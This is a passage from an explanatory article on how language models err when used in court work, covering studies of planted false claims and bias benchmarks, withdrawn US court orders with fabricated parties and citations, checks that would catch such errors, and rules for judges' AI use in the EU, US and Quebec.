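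The difference matters when the file is incomplete. Suppose Lindner's lawyer falsely tells the appeal court that the first judge found the list itemised. A model that simply prefers the official record will reject this claim, because the first judgment is in the file. If the lawyer also says that Weber received the list by email on 20 March, and no other document mentions an email, the same model may accept it. A model that checks each claim against the file would notice that nothing supports this one. If it also pointed out the first error, it would warn the reader to be careful with the lawyer's other statements.

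The 2.9% is uncertain. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified nearly all the rulings, and when three people labelled a sample, their majority confirmed only 5 of 15 supposed adoptions. Adjusting for this gives a rate of about 1%, although one person's labels alone would give 13%. Planted errors of legal reasoning, such as a false account of what a rule requires, might be adopted much more often, but Xie and colleagues did not test them.

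The same models had more trouble with a subtler task, in which they acted as chairs of parliamentary inquiries and reported witnesses' claims. Each claim came with two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted area. The models left out both limitations in 39% of the claims they cited. That rate is only a rough guide, because people who labelled a sample disagreed widely about what counted as leaving out a limitation. In a court case, the same error could turn an expert's finding about one damp wall into a finding about the whole flat.

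### Sex, origin and sympathy

*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tests whether models' decisions change with factors that shouldn't affect them. Its benchmark, JudiFair, contains 177,100 versions of case facts that vary 65 such factors, including traits of the people involved and features of the procedure. Tests on 16 models found widespread inconsistency and bias, according to the summary in *TriBench-Ko* (2026).

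This kind of test needs many cases, because a trait may shift decisions only slightly and the models' decisions also vary when the trait stays the same. Testing many factors can also produce false positives. Even if none of the 65 had any effect, about three per model would look significant at the usual 5% level. *LLMs on Trial* uses several statistical tests and robustness checks, so chance is unlikely to explain a pattern across most models.

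Stronger models did much better in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), an experiment that varied details of an accident case, such as how sympathetic a party was and where the court sat. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, regardless of sympathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it in 92% of cases and GPT-4o in 90%. But as the paper acknowledges, repeated runs of one model are like one judge answering many times, so a perfect score doesn't rule out bias in other cases. Sympathy is also less likely to influence a decision when the law points clearly to one result than when a court has to weigh interests or choose a sentence.

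*Judge AI* (2026) varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strong the relevant precedent was in an appeal, where only the precedent should matter. GPT-4o decided formalistically, more like the law students who had taken part in the same experiment than like the judges. If human judges respond to sympathy, a model could agree with them less often because it follows the rule more strictly.

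Assigning a model a role in the prompt can also introduce bias. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models make 432,000 decisions in US criminal cases while playing jurors with different political views. The assigned ideology strongly affected how severe the verdicts were, and an emotional statement by the defendant could lead to a worse outcome for them. The results are a reason for caution about giving a model a persona, but they don't show how the same models would decide without one.

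A model's bias can also affect a case before anyone decides it. *TriBench-Ko* pairs real Korean judgments with copies that differ only in a trait such as sex, nationality, regional origin or social status. The model then classifies a statement about the case, such as a summary or a proposed legal issue, as correct or incorrect. Suppose it accepts "whether the employer had good cause" as an issue when the dismissed worker is Korean but rejects it when the worker is foreign. Even an unbiased judge who relied on the model to identify the issues would then miss the foreign worker's best argument.

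## Errors in real court use and how they are checked

A model's error has to get past several people before it becomes part of a court's decision. Suppose Marta Weber lost at first instance because a law clerk had a model summarise the file, and the summary presented Lindner's date of 25 March as an established fact.

1. The clerk drafts an order dismissing the claim, since a list sent on day 24 is on time.
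2. Another clerk or the judge reviews the draft. If they compare it with the summary and not with the file, everything matches.
3. The judge signs, and the court enters the order on its docket, the official record of a case.
4. Weber's lawyer reads the order, sees no mention of the postmark, and asks for a correction or appeals.
5. The appeal court looks at the file. But appeal courts often defer to the lower court on questions of fact, so the wrong date may survive even this step.

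An error can also do harm before anyone drafts a decision. Hu and colleagues warn that when courts use models to sort incoming cases, misidentifying an issue can send a case into the wrong procedure and affect the parties' rights. Weber would probably find such an error harder to challenge, because courts don't usually give detailed reasons for how they sort cases.

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew decisions that had been entered on the docket with errors. Both later explained in writing what had happened.

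### The Mississippi restraining order

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. The state's lawyers reported errors in the order two days later. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, lists what an appeal court later found wrong with it:

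- It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case.
- It named as defendants two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles.
- It put four phrases in quotation marks, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in the law.
- It stated without evidence that the law had already led three institutions to cancel DEI programmes.
- It cited declarations (written testimony) from four people who do not appear in the record.

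The false plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association and the sorority Delta Sigma Theta. Vance and Bose (2025), in *AI ruling?*, reported that neither had a case pending in that court, so the names probably didn't come from another current case there. Both organisations might well have joined such a lawsuit, and a reader who didn't know the case would have had no reason to doubt the names.

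Wingate replaced the order on 23 July with a corrected version backdated to 20 July, and removed the original from public view. When the state asked him to restore the original to the docket, he refused, called the errors "clerical" and wrote that no further explanation was warranted. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, then asked him for an explanation. In a letter of 6 October, Grassley (2025) pointed out that a lawyer in another case assigned to Wingate had recently had to explain nonexistent citations under oath.

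Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket", and that the resulting draft was docketed by mistake before the usual review and citation checks. If that account is right, the clerk was using the tool to extract information, including who the parties are, which is the simplest question in this field, rather than to find the law or decide anything. The letter doesn't identify the model behind the tool or which errors came from it.

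Wingate also explained that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information, not "errors in core legal reasoning". That distinction is hard to maintain here because the court had to compare what the law bans with what the Constitution allows, so a false quotation from the law changes the minor premise. The claim about the three institutions also matters because a court that blocks a law at this stage normally has to find that waiting would cause serious harm, and cancelled programmes would be evidence of harm.

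The missed review also doesn't explain why the corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a 1974 appeal decision that does not exist. Vance and Bose had searched for it without success and reported this on 28 July 2025. Wingate did not mention the citation in his letter almost three months later. Either the corrected order wasn't reviewed either, or the reviewers fixed the errors the state had listed and missed one it hadn't.

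In August 2025 Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order, against parts of the law. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the judges at the hearing asked how the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. That is hard to answer because the reasons a court gives are usually the only evidence of what persuaded it.

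On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit set the injunction aside and ordered the case moved to another judge. Its opinion also criticised Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedents, blaming the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" (quoted in Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). Two of the three judges joined the opinion in full, and the third joined only the final paragraph, which contains the order.

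The Fifth Circuit imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Mississippi can enforce the law again in the meantime. The teachers, students and organisations who sued lost the protection they had won, partly because of errors they did not make, and have to argue the case again.

### The CorMedix opinion

Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued the other withdrawn decision on 30 June 2025, in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. The company had asked him to dismiss the claim. At that stage a US court generally assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win, so the allegations serve as the minor premise.

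The defence lawyers did not report any misnamed parties. In a parallel letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) sets out the three kinds of error they did report:

- The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making. One was that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".
- It quoted earlier decisions that do not contain the quoted words.
- It reported that courts had refused to dismiss certain cases when they had in fact dismissed them.

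The first error is worse than mistaking an allegation for a finding, because even the investors had not made the allegation. What a company told its investors is often the central question in such a case, so a false quotation could make an unmet condition of the claim appear met. The third error made Neals's refusal to dismiss look better supported than it was, and checking that each cited case exists would not have caught that error.

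The lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Neals (2025) explained in a 20 October letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. The intern had no permission, told nobody, and broke the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. As in Mississippi, the opinion was an early draft that reached the docket before review.

On 19 August Neals issued a new opinion and again refused to dismiss the case. The errors may therefore not have determined the result, though the same judge was reconsidering his own decision. Grassley was wrong to complain that the new opinion didn't mention the old one, since Neals quotes a footnote recording that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". But the quoted footnote doesn't mention AI or the false quotations, so a later reader wouldn't learn from it what was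 wrong with the draft.

Judge Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and has staff print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Judge Neals had banned generative AI for research and drafting only orally. He has now put the ban in writing and added to his review procedure.

Printing the cited cases is a good check for invented ones such as *Cousins*, which can't be printed because it doesn't exist. It wouldn't catch the 11 false plaintiffs, whose names have to be checked against the court's own file. A written ban is clearer than an oral one, but Neals's intern had already broken one rule, and a ban doesn't detect anything. Both judges describe the docketing of an unreviewed draft, but neither reports a technical barrier to it. A filing system that rejected any order without a completed checklist would address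 that mistake more directly.

### South Africa and India

In a South African case from 2026, Acting Judge Themba Khaba decided a dispute between two parents about where their children should go to school. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the judgment contained at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations. Three judges still upheld the decision on appeal because they considered its findings correct.

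One of them, Judge Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that the citations were consistent with AI hallucinations, and she referred Khaba to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, for investigation. At that point, the use of AI was suspected but not established. She also pointed out that acting judges are not clearly subject to the disciplinary process for permanent ones. According to Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026), she argued that the judiciary itself should control how courts develop, buy and use AI systems.

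For the parents, the appeal settled the matter, but it took three judges to establish that the result could stand without the citations.

The Indian Supreme Court took a stricter line with a company-law tribunal. Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court sets aside NCLT judgment for relying on hallucinated AI-generated citations* that the court set aside the tribunal's judgment in an insolvency case and warned that fake precedents are "invisible, insidious and catastrophic" to judicial decisions. "Invisible" is an exaggeration for a nonexistent case, since anyone with a database can check whether the case exists. The word better describes a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for.

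The same problem also occurs when officials make legal decisions outside the courts. In August 2026 the Gujarat High Court quashed a tax officer's order that relied on AI-generated case law, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026). The court called for strict verification and human oversight, and warned of contempt proceedings. Far more people receive decisions from tax offices than from courts, and many of them will not pay a lawyer to check the citations.

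### Which errors do the most damage

Each error in the next table could reverse the result of Weber's case, so the table ranks them from most to least serious by how far the damage spreads and how easily someone can undo it. Nobody has measured this, and a lawyer could reasonably change the order.

| Error | Deposit case | How far it spreads and how hard it is to undo | How easy it is to detect |
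|---|---|---|---|
| False rule | The order gives landlords 60 days | Later courts may follow the judgment | Easy if the rule doesn't exist, harder if it is real but misdescribed |
| Allegation reported as a finding | "The list went out on 25 March" | An appeal court may defer to the finding | Moderate, because the date really is in the file |
| Missed issue | The order ignores Lindner's argument that Weber appealed too late | Lindner can appeal, if it notices and can afford to | Hard, because there is no text to check |
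| Unsupported conclusion | The order accepts "kitchen damage, 400 euros" as itemised and gives no reason | An appeal court can redo the reasoning | Hard for an open standard, easy for a date |
| Swapped party | Weber has to pay Lindner | The court can usually correct it quickly | Very easy |

Swapping the parties is in theory the most harmful error, because the judgment then orders the winner to pay the loser, but both parties would notice at once. If the reasons make clear who won, the swap is a clerical mistake, which many legal systems let courts correct through a short procedure. Wingate relied on the US version, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. The procedure is much better suited to correcting a wrong name than invented testimony.

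Citations to nonexistent cases get most of the publicity and are among the easiest errors to find. Reporting an allegation as a finding is probably more dangerous, because the error reads like any other fact, a text search won't reveal it, and it may not be corrected on appeal.

The Mississippi claim about the three institutions may be an example. In its motion, quoted by Law&Crime, the state complained of allegations that were missing from the complaint, lacked evidence, or both, so it is unclear whether the plaintiffs ever made this one. The Magnolia Tribune's report on the August injunction named three institutions that had ended DEI programmes and attributed the information to the plaintiffs. By then, a reader would have had trouble telling whether the claim was an allegation, a finding or an invention.

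A missed issue is hard to notice for someone who sees only the draft, but the party who raised the argument can notice if the judgment doesn't address it. Even that party can't detect the error if the model left the argument out of an internal summary and the judge then dealt with it in one dismissive sentence, because the parties never see the summary.

### Which checks catch which errors

Most of the errors in the two US decisions needed no legal judgement to find:

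| Error | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|
| False plaintiffs and defendants | Compare every name and role with the current complaint |
| Phrases that are not in the law | Search the law for each quotation |
| Declarations by unknown people | Look for each one in the list of filings |
| A nonexistent case | Look it up |
| Quotations that are not in the cited decisions | Search each decision |
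| Quotations that the defendants never made | Search the cited source |
| Cancelled programmes without evidence | Require a paragraph or exhibit for each fact |
| Dismissals reported as refusals to dismiss | Read the result of each cited case |

A program could do the searches in the first six rows, except where spellings vary or a case is missing from the database. The filter for Italian tax judgments used such searches to remove nearly all invented references from a list. When comparing names, the program must also compare roles, or it will miss names that have been swapped.

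Linking each fact to a paragraph requires more care, because the link should record whether the paragraph is a party's submission, a piece of evidence, or a finding. For Weber, "25 March" would link to Lindner's submissions and "10 April" to the postmark. The label would show a reviewer that only the second date is supported by evidence, although both have a source.

The last row of the table is the hardest to check, because a person has to read the cited decision and understand how it ended. Models can help, within the limits that the tests on legal briefs showed.

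None of these checks finds an issue that the draft leaves out. To catch one, a second reader has to go through the parties' submissions and list the issues before seeing the draft, as the experts did when they evaluated the Italian system. Someone who starts with the draft will tend to check only what is in it. Wingate's second clerk reviews each draft independently, but Wingate doesn't say in his letter whether the clerk reads the file first. In a long case, listing the issues this way would take many hours and use up much of the time the model saved.

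No search can settle whether an open standard is met, for example whether "kitchen damage, 400 euros" is itemised. The judge has to work that out from the purpose of the rule and earlier decisions, preferably before reading the model's answer, to avoid being swayed by a persuasive draft.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

There seems to be no published study of how often judges or their clerks catch errors in drafts written with AI. The court cases are the best evidence available, but they don't provide a rate, because errors that reviewers catch in chambers never become public, and neither do errors that nobody catches.

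The judges in the two US cases say that no review took place, so the original errors are not evidence that review fails. This explanation comes from the judges themselves, and Robinson notes that the Fifth Circuit relied on Wingate's account of how the errors arose. The *Cousins* citation is better evidence that review can fail, because the court had already been warned about that order and still left a nonexistent case in the new version.

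People outside the judges' chambers found all the reported errors. The state's lawyers in Mississippi took two days to find them, and the defence lawyers in New Jersey took 22. Reporters found *Cousins* five days after the corrected order appeared. In South Africa, the citations were discovered on appeal.

This is somewhat reassuring, because each side in a case has a reason to look for mistakes in a decision it dislikes. But the protection is uneven. Both US decisions went against defendants with professional lawyers who knew the record. Someone without a lawyer may not recognise a false citation, and an opponent who benefits from an error has less reason to look for it. If one party never takes part, as in some of the employment cases that the tribunal decided without hearing the employer, perhaps nobody outside the court will check the decision.

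The errors these readers caught were also easy to spot, because lawyers know their clients' names and what their clients have said. In none of the examples here did someone catch an AI tool's subtle misjudgement about whether the facts met a condition. Such errors may be rare in court decisions, or they may look like ordinary judicial mistakes that nobody thinks to blame on AI.

Another risk, according to Hu and colleagues, is that judges may follow AI recommendations selectively, for example by accepting those that agree with what they already think. Such a judge might question a model's correct answer and accept its wrong one, so human review doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

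### Rules for judges

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. This covers every part of the legal syllogism. The Act allows these systems but requires safeguards such as human oversight and record-keeping. It exempts purely administrative aids, such as tools for anonymising judgments.

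Under the original text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer be right. The classification also depends on a system's intended use. A clerk who pastes a file into a general-purpose chatbot may be using a product its maker never intended for courts, and both US cases involved general-purpose products.

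US federal courts have only interim guidance, issued on 31 July 2025, eight days after both judges had withdrawn their decisions. The courts declined to share the document, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, but their director summarised it in a letter to Grassley. The letter, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), includes these points:

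- Judges and staff should not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.
- They should use extreme caution if AI helps with novel legal questions.
- They should review and independently verify everything that AI produces.
- They remain accountable for all work done with its help.
- They should consider whether to disclose its use.

These are recommendations, and individual courts can decide which tasks to allow. Some judges allow many. Judge Goddard, for example, uses AI for work ranging from routine tasks to first drafts of orders, under guidelines she wrote for her chambers, according to Bloomberg Government. She warns that other judges may not realise that their student assistants learned to write with generative AI, and that these assistants may assume it is acceptable.

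Quebec's courts adopted much stricter guidelines in 2026, after *La Presse* reported that a judge's AI-written decision cited fake cases. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), a lawyer's account of the guidelines, judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate their own text, to do administrative work, and to find information in specified sources. They may not use it to carry out legal reasoning, analyse facts, assess evidence, decide the outcome or draft the reasons.

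In Weber's case, a Quebec judge could ask a model to find every mention of the postmark but not to decide whether the list was late. The excluded tasks are roughly those whose results are difficult to check. Searching can also go wrong, because the model may return Lindner's submission and overlook the postmark.

The US guidance, as summarised, would have allowed the Mississippi clerk to use AI to summarise the docket, provided someone verified the result. Quebec's guidelines would have allowed the clerk to search the docket with AI, but not to draft the order's reasons with it.
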